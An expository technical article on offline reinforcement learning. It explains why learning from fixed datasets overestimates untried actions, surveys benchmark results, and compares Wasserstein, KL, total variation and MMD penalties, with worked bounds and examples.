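# Pessimism against model error in offline reinforcement learning: Wasserstein penalties on policies and learned dynamics

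## What goes wrong when a policy is learned from a fixed dataset?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called an agent, to make decisions in sequence. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. Over many rounds, it adjusts how it chooses actions to increase its total reward. It usually learns by trial and error, but in offline reinforcement learning it has only a fixed set of recorded transitions and no further contact with the environment. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain that this restriction can be worth accepting when the environment consists of patients, students or customers. An accurate simulator of such an environment is hard to build, and an online learner would run its poor early experiments on real people, a risk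 that learning from logs of ordinary operation avoids.

Learning from a fixed dataset is a severe handicap, and a shortage of data is only part of the reason. Standard algorithms trained this way tend to favor actions whose value they have misestimated. Many remedies are pessimistic, meaning that they penalize a policy more the further it strays from what the data support. Researchers measure that distance in several ways, including the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into another.

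### States, policies and values

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition distribution P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. For a simulated running robot, the state is its position, joint angles and speeds, the action is a set of torques at the joints, and the reward is mostly the distance it covers in that time step.

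A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. In the discounted version, which most offline work uses, that sum is the expected discounted return:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. The value function V(s) is the same expectation for an agent that starts in state s and follows π:

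V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s]

The Q-function fixes the first action as well. The agent starts in s, takes a whether or not π would have chosen it, and follows π from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

Everything after the first step is itself a return, so the Q-function obeys a recursive equation, the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)], with s′ drawn from P and a′ from π

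We can also use this equation to compute Q. Putting any guess at Q into the right-hand side gives a better guess on the left, and repeating this step improves it further. Each step is called a Bellman update. As Jiang and Xie recall, it multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so fifty updates at γ = 0.9 remove more than 99 per cent of that error.

That recipe evaluates a policy someone already has. To find a better one, Q-learning replaces the policy's action a′ with the action that currently looks best, and moves Q(s, a) towards the target

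y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the maximum running over all actions a′

When actions are continuous, as with joint torques, a program can't list them all to find the one with the highest Q-value. Actor-critic methods instead train a critic network to estimate Q and an actor network to output actions with high estimated Q-values. Soft actor-critic, a widely used method, also rewards the actor for keeping some randomness in its actions. The maximization is now approximate, but training still moves the actor towards whichever actions have the highest Q-values under the critic.

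In offline learning, s, a, r and s′ all come from the dataset. The next action a′ does not.

### An untried action, step by step

The behaviour policy is the policy, mixture of policies, or group of people whose actions the dataset records. The learned policy is the one being trained. It can choose out-of-distribution actions, meaning actions that the dataset rarely or never shows in the given state. *Offline Reinforcement Learning (2020)*, a tutorial on the field, describes the whole task as answering "what if" questions about what would have happened had the agent done something else. It identifies the difficulty as distribution shift, the difference between the states and actions in the dataset and those the learned policy meets.

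Take a delivery robot at a junction, in a state s′ with three possible actions. The numbers are invented.

| Action at the junction | Times recorded | True value | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 400 | 10 | 10.2 |
| Straight on | 100 | 8 | 7.9 |
| Right | 0 | 2 | 15 |

The estimates for the two recorded actions are close to the true values. No data supports the estimate of 15 for turning right. If the program keeps its values in a table, 15 is the number it started with; if it uses a neural network, 15 is what the network outputs when it extrapolates from other inputs. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the result extrapolation error, and note that without similar data nearby the estimate "may be arbitrarily bad".

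Now the algorithm processes a recorded transition that led from an earlier state s to the junction, with reward 1. The correct target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The maximum falls on the right turn, so the algorithm computes 1 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.5 instead and raises its estimate for a well-documented action by 4.5. One state further back, again with reward 1, the target becomes 1 + 0.9 × 14.5 = 14.05 when it should be 10. Discounting shrinks the error by 10% at each step, but the error still reaches every state from which recorded transitions lead to the junction. Fujimoto and colleagues derive exactly how the error spreads in a finite problem. The error at a state-action pair is the sum of a local part, which comes from the mismatch between the true next-state probabilities and their frequencies in the dataset, and γ times the average error at the next state-action pairs.

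A neural network can make this worse because it shares its parameters across all inputs. Raising the estimates of recorded pairs may also raise the estimate for the right turn, which raises the targets again, and no recorded transition corrects the estimate for the right turn.

Had the network guessed 4 for the right turn, the maximum would have fallen on the left turn and the mistake would have done no harm. Underestimates of untried actions drop out; overestimates enter the target. This is why errors that cancel on average still push values upwards. Suppose all three actions are truly worth 10, the two recorded estimates are exact, and the untried one comes out at 5 or 15 with equal probability. Every estimate is right on average, yet the largest of the three is 10 half the time and 15 the other half, which averages 12.5. If the untried estimate varies only between 9 and 11, the average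 maximum is 10.5. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning (2021)* gives the general statement, a consequence of Jensen's inequality:

E[max Q̂(s, a)] − max Q(s, a) ≥ 0

Here Q̂ is an estimate with zero average error and Q is the true optimal value. The bias grows with the spread of the errors, which is likely to be widest where the dataset has the fewest samples.

An online agent makes the same mistake but corrects it by turning right, collecting a return near 2, and lowering its estimate. The overestimate is even useful, because it leads the agent to try the action. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation (2021)* calls this self-correction and points out that the offline setting lacks it. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning with a table of values, run on a fixed dataset, converges to the optimal values of a different decision process, where every unrecorded action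 ends the episode and gives its own initial estimate as a reward. In the example, the robot is solving a process where turning right ends the episode with a reward of 15.

### The failure in experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues tested an actor-critic method called DDPG on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two agents trained side by side with the same algorithm on the same growing stream of data. The only difference was that one agent chose the actions that produced the data. The other agent did much worse in every trial. When the researchers instead trained the algorithm on a million transitions from an expert, it soon began choosing actions the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged.

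Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran a broader test on four simulated robots. For each robot, they trained a policy online to a middling level of performance, then used it with various amounts of added noise to record five datasets of a million transitions each. They then trained ordinary soft actor-critic on these datasets, with no safeguard against actions not tried in the data.

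| Robot | Return of the half-trained policy | Offline soft actor-critic, range over five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,206 | 5,093 to 6,174 |
| Ant | 1,241 | −1,498 to 0 |
| Hopper | 1,202 | 0.3 to 701 |
| Walker2d | 1,439 | 109 to 214 |

The algorithm learned in HalfCheetah, where it beat the half-trained policy on every dataset, but failed in the other three environments. The zero for Ant marks a run in which the Q-values grew until they overflowed. Offline methods have long included some safeguard against such failures, so these results don't reflect current practice.

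The HalfCheetah exception did not last. A year later Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, released a collection of datasets and simulators that became the field's standard benchmark. It covers running robots, mazes, a robotic hand, a kitchen, traffic control and driving. For the running robots the datasets differ in who produced them: "random" data come from an untrained policy, "medium" data from a half-trained one, "medium-replay" data from everything a policy did on its way to the medium level, and "medium-expert" data from a mixture of medium and expert behaviour. To compare results across tasks, the benchmark rescales each return to a normalised score:

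normalised score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A random policy thus scores 0 and an expert 100. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning (2026)* lists the two reference returns for HalfCheetah as −280.18 and 12,135, so the lowest HalfCheetah return in the table above, 5,093, corresponds to a score of about 43. On D4RL's medium dataset for the same robot, offline soft actor-critic scored −4.3, slightly worse than a random policy.

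Both of those datasets hold a million transitions from a half-trained soft actor-critic policy. On D4RL's random data the score was 30.5, which fits the overestimation explanation, because a random policy tries more actions in the states it visits. However, Wu and colleagues reported results with tuned settings, while Fu and colleagues mostly used defaults. Tuning may therefore explain part of the gap between 43 and −4.3, but unprotected learning on HalfCheetah was unreliable either way.

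*Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports that D4RL is still the default benchmark, although its software is no longer maintained. The paper's library regenerates many D4RL tasks on current simulators. It also hosts new datasets for the running robots, with stronger reference experts. These experts' returns are 1.34 times the D4RL expert's on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times on Walker2d, so a score of 100 on the new datasets represents a better policy than the same score in older papers.

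### Learning inside a model

The discussion so far covers model-free methods, which learn values from the data alone. Model-based methods first fit a dynamics model P̂(s′ | s, a) to the dataset to predict the next state from a state and an action. They then train the policy partly or wholly on rollouts, which are sequences of imagined transitions generated by running the policy in the model. This is appealing because the model can predict the outcome of the right turn, which the dataset doesn't show.

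That answer may be false. Suppose the model predicts that turning right leads to open road when it actually leads to a ditch. Rollouts now supply hundreds of imagined high-return right turns, which appear to support the estimate of 15. Even value learning that is flawless with respect to the model can then produce a policy that drives into the ditch. This is called model exploitation. The policy scores well in the model by steering to places where the model's errors raise its predicted return. The selection effect is the same as before, except that the optimiser now searches over the model's errors as well as the Q-function's.

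Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *NeoRL*, measured how severe these problems are on a benchmark that imitates industrial conditions, where operators act cautiously and logs are short. Its tasks include three running robots, industrial control, stock trading and managing electricity demand. The data come from policies at roughly 25, 50 or 75 per cent of expert return (low, medium and high), in sets of up to 99, 999 or 9,999 trajectories. One method they tested uses PPO, a standard algorithm, to train a policy entirely on ten-step rollouts that start from recorded states. Short rollouts keep prediction errors from accumulating, but they can introduce an overestimation of their own.

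On HalfCheetah with 999 medium-quality trajectories, the behaviour policy earned a return of 5,568, while PPO trained in the learned model earned −9. The researchers had picked the model with the lowest prediction error on held-out data, so good average accuracy on recorded behaviour did not prevent the failure. Adding a penalty on the divergence between the learned policy and an imitation of the behaviour policy raised the return to 6,060, almost the same as imitation alone (6,077). MOPO, which trains several dynamics models and subtracts an estimate of their uncertainty from the reward, reached 7,958.

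MOPO's margin did not carry over. On Hopper, with data of the same grade and size, it scored 20, while PPO with the divergence penalty scored 2,312. Qin and colleagues concluded that model-based methods did worse overall than model-free ones, but more recent results weaken that conclusion. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism (2025)* compiles average scores on the benchmark's running robots: 28.5 for MOPO, 56.1 for the model-free method CQL, and up to 73.3 for newer model-based methods. In *NeoRL-2*, Gao, Tu and colleagues (2025) added harder tasks, with delayed effects, outside disturbances and safety constraints, and found that current methods still often struggle to beat the policy that collected the data.

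### Choosing by a low estimate

Pessimism means choosing a policy by a deliberately low estimate of its return, lower where the dataset offers less support. In its simplest form the algorithm maximises

L(π) = Ĵ(π) − λ × penalty(π)

where Ĵ(π) is the ordinary estimate, the penalty grows with distance from the data, and λ is the penalty weight. At the junction, suppose the deduction is 0.5 for each recorded action and 8 for the untried one. The estimates become 9.7, 7.4 and 7, the robot turns left, and the target for the preceding state is 1 + 0.9 × 9.7 = 9.73, a little under the true 10.

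If the low estimate L(π) is at most the true return J(π) for every policy π, then the policy π̂ that maximises L satisfies J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π) for any other policy π. Its true return is therefore at least as high as the low estimate for any policy, including the behaviour policy. This guarantee fails if the penalty is too small to keep L below J. A penalty that is too large preserves the guarantee, but the bound becomes too low to be useful and the algorithm ignores good actions along with bad ones. This robot, for example, would never have found out if the right turn had truly been worth 15. The range of penalties between these extremes depends on coverage, which is how well the dataset represents the states and actions a given policy would visit.

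The distance in the formula can be between actions. A policy penalty, such as the one Wu and colleagues use, compares the learned policy's actions, π(· | s), with the behaviour policy's actions in the same state, π_b(· | s), and doesn't use a dynamics model.

The distance can instead be between distributions over next states. For a given state and action, it compares the model's prediction P̂(· | s, a) with the true distribution P(· | s, a). This distance is the model error, and an uncertainty penalty subtracts an amount proportional to it from the reward. P is unknown away from the data, so a method has to estimate the distance by some proxy, as MOPO does with its several models.

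Or the distance can be between the state-action pairs that two policies visit over time. The object to compare is the occupancy measure,

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

which is the discounted share of its time that a policy spends at each pair under given dynamics. Fujimoto and colleagues put the principle in these terms: "a policy should induce a similar state-action visitation to the batch".

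A policy can be close to the data by one of these distances and far from it by another. A robot that steers one degree off the recorded course in every state stays close in actions, but after a hundred steps it may be on ground that no trajectory in the dataset crossed. The model may also accurately predict the outcome of an action far from anything recorded. Writers use "divergence from the model" loosely for all three distances, but the phrase is literally wrong for each, because a policy penalty involves no model, model error is the model's distance from the true dynamics, and occupancy measures compare where policies go.

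## What does the Wasserstein distance measure, and how does it differ from the alternatives?

Any penalty on distance from the data requires a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, whether they describe actions, next states or visited state-action pairs. The usual measures can disagree, with one giving 0.1 where another gives infinity. Much of the disagreement arises because only some measures account for the distance between outcomes. If every recorded driver steered at 10 degrees, the Wasserstein distance from the data is small for a policy that steers at 11 degrees and large for one that steers at 90. Measures that compare probabilities point by point give both policies the same value, since neither angle appears in the data.

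### The cost of moving probability

*Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) traces the idea to Gaspard Monge, who asked in 1781 how to move a pile of sand into a ditch with the least carrying. Let the distribution P be the pile and Q the ditch, each with a volume of 1. A coupling is a plan that specifies how much sand goes from each place x in the pile to each place y in the ditch. It must use the whole pile and exactly fill the ditch. Formally, it is a joint distribution of (X, Y) in which X has distribution P and Y has distribution Q.

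The 1-Wasserstein distance is the average distance the sand travels under the cheapest plan:

W₁(P, Q) = min E[‖X − Y‖], the minimum running over all couplings of P and Q

The 2-Wasserstein distance squares each distance before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

W₂(P, Q) = √(min E[‖X − Y‖²])

Suppose P has half its mass at 0 and half at 1, while Q has half at 1 and half at 2. One plan moves each half by 1. Another leaves the half at 1 in place and moves the half at 0 to 2. The average distance is 1 under both plans, so W₁ = 1 and both are optimal. The average squared distance is 1 under the first plan and 2 under the second, so W₂ = 1 and only the first plan is optimal.

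Because W₂ squares distances, it weights long moves more heavily and is never smaller than W₁. If 1 per cent of the mass must move 10 units and the rest stays put, W₁ is 0.1 but W₂ is 1. The choice between them therefore matters for a policy that occasionally takes an extreme action.

### The dual form

There is a second way to arrive at W₁, with no transport plan in it. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most it can change per unit of distance between its inputs, and a 1-Lipschitz function changes by at most 1 per unit. The dual form is

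W₁(P, Q) = sup { E[f(X)] − E[f(Y)] }, the supremum running over all 1-Lipschitz functions f

where X has distribution P and Y has distribution Q.

One direction follows directly from the Lipschitz condition. For any 1-Lipschitz function f and any coupling of X and Y, E[f(X)] − E[f(Y)] = E[f(X) − f(Y)] ≤ E[‖X − Y‖], so the gap between the two expectations cannot exceed the transport cost of any plan.

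To see why some function closes the gap, imagine a haulier who buys the sand at the pile and sells it back at the ditch, with a posted price at every location. The customer will refuse if the price difference between two places exceeds the distance between them, so the prices must form a 1-Lipschitz function. The haulier would like the price to rise by the full distance along every route in the cheapest plan. If no price list could do that for all the routes at once, the conflict would reveal a cheaper way to match piles with ditches, and the plan would not have been the cheapest. In the example above, a price equal to the location works. The sand costs 0.5 on average at P and sells for 1.5 at Q, and the profit of 1 proves that no plan can cost less than 1. (The haulier's price is −f in the formula, which is just as Lipschitz as f.)

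### Three classes of test function

The dual form belongs to a larger family. An integral probability metric is the largest difference in average value that any function from a chosen class F shows between two distributions:

d(P, Q) = sup |E[f(X)] − E[f(Y)]|, the supremum running over all f in F

The choice of F determines the distance:

- **Total variation** allows every function with values between 0 and 1. The best choice is 1 wherever P has more probability than Q and 0 elsewhere, so total variation is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any event. (Some authors allow values from −1 to 1, which doubles it.)
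- **1-Wasserstein** allows every 1-Lipschitz function, however large its values.
- **Maximum mean discrepancy**, or MMD, allows smooth functions built from a kernel k(x, y), a similarity score such as exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), with a limit of 1 on their size in a norm that the kernel defines.

For MMD, the supremum has a closed form. With X′ and Y′ as independent second draws from P and Q,

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)]

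A class of functions can also be too small. As Chewi and colleagues point out, linear functions alone detect only a difference in means, so they would not distinguish a steady policy from an erratic one with the same average action.

In reinforcement learning, the function being averaged is the value function, and each class corresponds to an assumption about it. The Wasserstein distance gives a tight bound on the error in value only where nearby states have similar values. Suppose values lie between 0 and 100, and a dynamics model predicts that the delivery robot will stop 0.1 metres past where it really stops. The total variation distance between the predicted and true positions, treated as point distributions, is 1, which bounds the error in value only by 100. If the value function also changes by at most 5 per metre, the Wasserstein bound is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. But if the edge of a ditch lies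 within those 0.1 metres and the value drops by 50 across it, the Lipschitz constant is at least 500, and the Wasserstein bound is at least 50.

### Comparing densities point by point

The other large family works with the ratio of two densities, p(x)/q(x). An f-divergence averages some convex function φ of that ratio:

D(P‖Q) = E[φ(p(Y)/q(Y))], with Y drawn from Q

Taking φ(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which is the same as

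KL(P‖Q) = E[log(p(X)/q(X))], with X drawn from P

The KL divergence of P from Q is infinite whenever P gives positive probability to a region where Q gives none. The φ-divergence with φ(t) = |t − 1|/2 is total variation. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, prove that total variation, up to a scale factor, is the only non-trivial measure that is both an integral probability metric and a φ-divergence.

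The simplest test is a pair of point masses, one at 0 and the other at a distance d. The only possible transport plan moves all the mass from 0 to d.

| Distance d | Total variation | KL | W₁ and W₂ | MMD (Gaussian kernel, σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | infinite | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite | 1 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1 | infinite | 10 | 1.41 |

Total variation and KL jump as soon as the points separate and then stay constant, so a learning algorithm can't use them to determine which way to move. MMD increases with distance when the points are close but flattens out once they are several kernel widths apart.

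*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) makes the same comparison for a dynamics model. In its example, the real environment randomly adds or subtracts a constant c₁, and the model adds or subtracts c₂. KL is infinite unless the constants are equal, however close they are. Total variation is 1 whenever the two sets of outcomes don't overlap, but the Wasserstein distance is |c₁ − c₂|. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Regularization via Optimal Transport Maps* (Omura, Mukuta and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that density ratios become unstable when two policies share no actions, and that they ignore how similar the actions are.

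These examples somewhat understate KL's usefulness, because many policies and models are Gaussian and so overlap everywhere. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ and means d apart, KL is d²/(2σ²), which is finite and grows with d. At d = 1, it is 0.5 for σ = 1 and 5,000 for σ = 0.01, while both Wasserstein distances are 1 in each case. KL thus measures the gap relative to the spread. That can be an advantage in offline learning, since a deviation of one unit from a very precise behaviour policy falls outside the data. The Wasserstein distance does not account for this, and can rank an untried action as closer than a recorded one.

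### Two Gaussians and Brenier's theorem

For one-dimensional Gaussians with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the 2-Wasserstein distance has a closed form:

W₂² = (m₁ − m₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

Suppose steering angles are Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 degree under the behaviour policy, and mean 3 and standard deviation 5 degrees under the learned policy. Then W₂² = 3² + (5 − 1)² = 25, so W₂ is 5 degrees. KL depends on the order of the two policies. It is about 14.9 from the learned policy to the behaviour policy, because the learned policy often picks angles that the behaviour policy almost never picks, and only 1.3 in the other direction. When an action has several independent components, as in many Gaussian policies, W₂² is the sum of the same expression over the components.

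Switching to radians changes W₂ to 0.087 but leaves KL the same. A Wasserstein penalty on a state that mixes metres with radians per second therefore depends on how the state variables are scaled.

The optimal plan in this example sends each angle x to 3 + 5x, which is the derivative of the convex function 3x + 2.5x². This follows from Brenier's theorem. Under squared distance, if P has a density, the optimal plan sends all the mass at each point to a single destination, and the map from points to destinations is unique and is the gradient of a convex function. In one dimension, the derivative of a convex function never decreases, so the mass keeps its order. This is why the plan that carried mass from 0 past 1 to 2 was not optimal under W₂. In higher dimensions, the gradient condition means that no group of points could lower the total squared distance by exchanging destinations in a cycle.

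The converse makes the theorem useful for computation. If the gradient of any convex function maps P to another distribution, that map has the smallest average squared displacement of any map between the two. An algorithm can therefore train a convex function and compute W₂² as the average squared displacement, as Omura and colleagues do for policies. The density requirement is a real restriction, though. A behaviour policy that always takes the same action in a given state puts all its mass on one point, and no map can send one point to several destinations.

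### What each distance needs in practice

KL is easy to compute when both densities have known formulas, for instance when two networks output the means and standard deviations of Gaussians. The behaviour policy is usually known only through recorded actions, so using such a formula requires fitting a density to them first. Estimating KL from samples alone is much harder. Sriperumbudur and colleagues note that a standard estimator can converge arbitrarily slowly, depending on the distributions, and gets harder to implement as the dimension rises. Estimating total variation directly from samples fails for continuous distributions. Two finite samples almost surely share no point, so the estimate is 1 even if both came from the same distribution.

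MMD needs only samples and a kernel, because its closed form consists of averages over pairs of points. W₁ can also be estimated from samples. For two one-dimensional samples of equal size, it is the average gap between values of the same rank. In higher dimensions, Sriperumbudur and colleagues obtain it from a linear program that chooses a value of f at every sample point and constrains each pair of values to differ by no more than the distance between the points. An auxiliary network can replace f, though Omura and colleagues found such training unstable.

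### Sampling error in high dimensions

Even an exact solution to the linear program inherits the error of the samples. Let Pₙ be the distribution that puts equal mass on n independent samples from P, and let P lie in a cube of side 1 in D dimensions. Chewi and colleagues show that the average of W₁(Pₙ, P) is at most a constant times

- n^(−1/2) for D = 1,
- (log n / n)^(1/2) for D = 2,
- n^(−1/D) for D ≥ 3,

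where the constant also grows with √D. Halving the error for D ≥ 3 thus takes about 2^D times as many samples. An action of the simulated robot HalfCheetah consists of 6 numbers, which makes the factor 64. Its state consists of 17, which makes it 131,072. A cleverer estimator won't help in general, because for any estimator there is some distribution on the cube for which the error shrinks no faster than n^(−1/D).

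*Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) explains geometrically why the distance is hard to estimate from samples in high dimensions. The number of balls of radius ε needed to cover a D-dimensional region is proportional to ε^(−D). If ε is much smaller than n^(−1/D), balls around the n sample points leave a substantial part of the region uncovered, and the mass there has to travel at least ε to reach a sample. In simulations with 250 points from each of two distributions, Sriperumbudur and colleagues found a large resulting bias in the estimated distance when D was large.

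Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, prove that the convergence rate depends on the distribution's intrinsic dimension, which may be smaller than the number of coordinates. They also prove that convergence can be much faster with few samples than in the long run. A robot with a regular gait plausibly visits only a low-dimensional set of its possible states, which would make convergence faster. But recorded trajectories aren't independent samples, and *Dimension-free Convergence Rate in Sliced Wasserstein Distance for Empirical Measures* (2026) describes the same curse of dimensionality for samples from Markov processes.

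That paper studies the sliced Wasserstein distance, which avoids the problem by projecting both distributions onto many lines and averaging the one-dimensional distances. MMD avoids it too, since with a kernel that never exceeds 1, its average sampling error is at most n^(−1/2) in any dimension. Chewi and colleagues caution that MMD converges quickly partly because it is less sensitive to differences between distributions. A small MMD is therefore weaker evidence than a small W₁ that two distributions are close.

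The sampling problem is worse for some penalties than for others. Actions have few dimensions, and a penalty between Gaussian policies can use the closed form, as can a comparison between Gaussian predictions of the next state. Occupancy measures generally have no closed form, and for HalfCheetah they cover 23 dimensions (17 for the state and 6 for the action). With a million samples, n^(−1/23) is still 0.55, compared with 0.001 for n^(−1/2).

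## Why does staying close to the recorded actions limit overestimated values?

A fixed dataset gives a critic evidence about the recorded actions but little about any others. If the critic's error changes only gradually as the action changes, it is nearly the same for a recorded action and one close to it. A policy that stays close to the recorded actions then has little room to exploit overestimates. This can be stated as an inequality using the 1-Wasserstein distance.

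### The bound

Take a state s in the dataset. Let Q̂ be the critic's estimate, Q the true Q-function that it approximates, and e the error:

e(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − Q(s, a)

Assume that e is L-Lipschitz in the action. If Q̂ and Q have Lipschitz constants L₁ and L₂, then L is at most L₁ + L₂. It can be far smaller, because two steep functions that rise and fall together differ by a nearly constant amount.

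Write E_π[e] for the average of e(s, a) when π chooses the action. Since e/L is 1-Lipschitz, it is one of the test functions in the dual form of W₁, which gives

E_π[e] − E_πb[e] ≤ L × W₁(π, π_b)

Here π is the learned policy, π_b is the behaviour policy, and the distance is between their actions in state s. Replacing e by Q̂ − Q in the first term and rearranging gives a lower bound on the true value:

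E_π[Q] ≥ E_π[Q̂] − E_πb[e] − L × W₁(π, π_b)

The true value is at least the estimate minus both the average error on recorded actions and a penalty for distance from those actions. *Explaining Off-Policy Actor-Critic From A Bias-Variance Perspective* (Fan and Ramadge, 2021) proves the dual-form step as a lemma, but applies it to a Q-function instead of the Q-function's error.

The middle term disappears if we ask only how much better the learned policy's actions are than the recorded ones:

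true gain ≥ estimated gain − L × W₁(π, π_b)

A critic that overrates every action in a state by 20 therefore does no harm to the choice within that state.

### A choice between two policies

Suppose L = 5, and two candidate policies differ from the behaviour policy as follows.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the behaviour policy | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Estimated gain | 0.8 | 3.0 |
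| Penalty, 5 × distance | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Lowest possible true gain | 0.3 | −2.0 |
| Highest possible true gain | 1.3 | 8.0 |

The last row follows because the distance is symmetric, so the same argument limits underestimates. A learner without a penalty chooses B (3.0 against 0.8), while a penalised learner chooses A (0.3 against −2.0). B may be the better policy, but only A is sure to improve on the recorded actions. If L were below about 2.4, the penalised learner would choose B, and if L were above 8, it would reject both and keep to the behaviour policy.

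The penalty can make the learner pass over a better policy, but the resulting loss is limited. The penalised estimate of a policy's gain is at most 2L × W₁ below its true gain, so the chosen policy is worse than any alternative by at most 2L times the alternative's distance from the data. This limit is 1.0 for an alternative as close to the data as A and 10 for one as distant as B.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a general bound on the loss from choosing the option with the highest estimated value. The bound is the sum of two terms. The first is the largest overestimate among all the options, and the second is small if there is at least one good option that the estimate doesn't undervalue much. A large enough penalty removes the first term, and a good policy near the data keeps the second small.

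### Errors that build up over time

The average error on recorded actions matters again when the critic has to predict returns. It depends on the policy's distance from the data too, because the Bellman target for a recorded action uses the learned policy's next action. Fan and Ramadge bound this error by a sampling term, which shrinks as the number of trajectories grows, plus

(Bellman error + 2L_A × W₁) / (1 − γ)

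L_A is a Lipschitz constant for both Q̂ and Q, and W₁ is now an average over recorded states. The Bellman error is the average gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation. Their analysis concerns agents that keep adding to their data, where the behaviour policy is the mixture of all past policies.

With L_A = 2.5, the Lipschitz constant of e is at most 5, as in the example. If the learned policy stays 0.1 away from the data on average and γ = 0.9, the distance term is 5 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 5, ten times the penalty for policy A in a single state. Fan and Ramadge add that L_A itself may grow with the horizon. L_A stays small if the policy quickly corrects a disturbed action, but it can be as large as a multiple of 1/(1 − γ) if the disturbance carries through to every later step. In that case, the distance term grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ).

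### If the error is only bounded

The total variation version doesn't need the error to change gradually. Suppose e stays within an interval of width R. Subtracting the lower end of the interval and dividing by R gives a function with values between 0 and 1, which is a test function for total variation. Hence

E_π[e] − E_πb[e] ≤ R × TV(π, π_b)

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, true values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). If the critic's estimates are limited to the same range, R is at most 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.9 and 200 for γ = 0.99. Using this bound avoids having to guess a Lipschitz constant, but the penalty can be very large.

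The table below applies this bound to policies A and B with R = 10. Each policy is the behaviour policy shifted by 0.1 or 1.0, so the Wasserstein bounds are 0.3 and −2.0 in every row.

| Behaviour policy | TV for A | TV for B | Lower bound for A | Lower bound for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same action | 1 | 1 | −9.2 | −7.0 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.38 | 1.00 | −3.0 | −7.0 |
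| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.4 | −0.8 |

In the first row, both policies receive the full penalty, so B ranks above A even though B moves ten times as far. In the last row, the behaviour policy is so spread out that total variation gives the better bound for both policies.

An inequality in *Distributional Offline Policy Evaluation with Predictive Error Guarantees* (2023) bounds W₁ on a bounded set by the set's diameter times the total variation distance. If the width R of the error's range is derived only from the error being L-Lipschitz on a bounded action set, then R equals L times the set's diameter, and the Wasserstein bound is at least as tight as the total variation bound. The total variation bound can be tighter only if there is separate reason to think the error has a smaller range.

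Buckman and colleagues analyse a penalty that equals, in each state, the total variation distance divided by (1 − γ)² and multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1. For γ = 0.99 and a weight of 1, the penalty is 10,000 times the distance, while no policy can be worth more than 100. By their calculation, a weight of 1 − γ already makes the method identical to imitation.

They also object that the penalty persists however much data there is. In their experiments on a small grid, with up to 200,000 recorded transitions, the method stayed close to imitation, while one that penalised estimated uncertainty approached the best policy. A Wasserstein penalty with a fixed weight has the same defect. More data may flatten the error and so reduce the L that the bound requires, but the penalty's weight does not fall to match.

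### Why small changes should be cheap

KL is infinite if the learned policy takes any action that the behaviour policy never takes. A KL penalty therefore allows the learned policy to change how often it takes each recorded action, but not to take a slightly different one. If a controller always applied a torque of 2.0 where 2.1 would have been better, the Wasserstein penalty for switching to 2.1 is only 0.1L, which is the most that the error can increase over that distance.

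Park, Li and Levine (2025), in *Flow Q-Learning*, call such a penalty metric-aware, meaning that it accounts for the distance between actions. They contrast their own penalty, which is based on W₂², with the KL and χ² penalties (both f-divergences) that they attribute to several earlier methods. They concede in a footnote that the difference may vanish in practice, for instance with Gaussian policies, where KL also penalizes small moves only lightly unless the policies are very narrow.

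Squaring the distance weakens the guarantee. For any penalty weight α > 0,

L × W₁ ≤ L × W₂ ≤ α × W₂² + L²/(4α)

so a squared penalty gives a lower bound only after we subtract a further constant. The constant is the same for every policy and doesn't affect the ranking. With L = α = 5 it is 1.25. Policy A's penalised gain is 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75, still well above B's −2.0, but its guaranteed gain is now −0.5 instead of 0.3.

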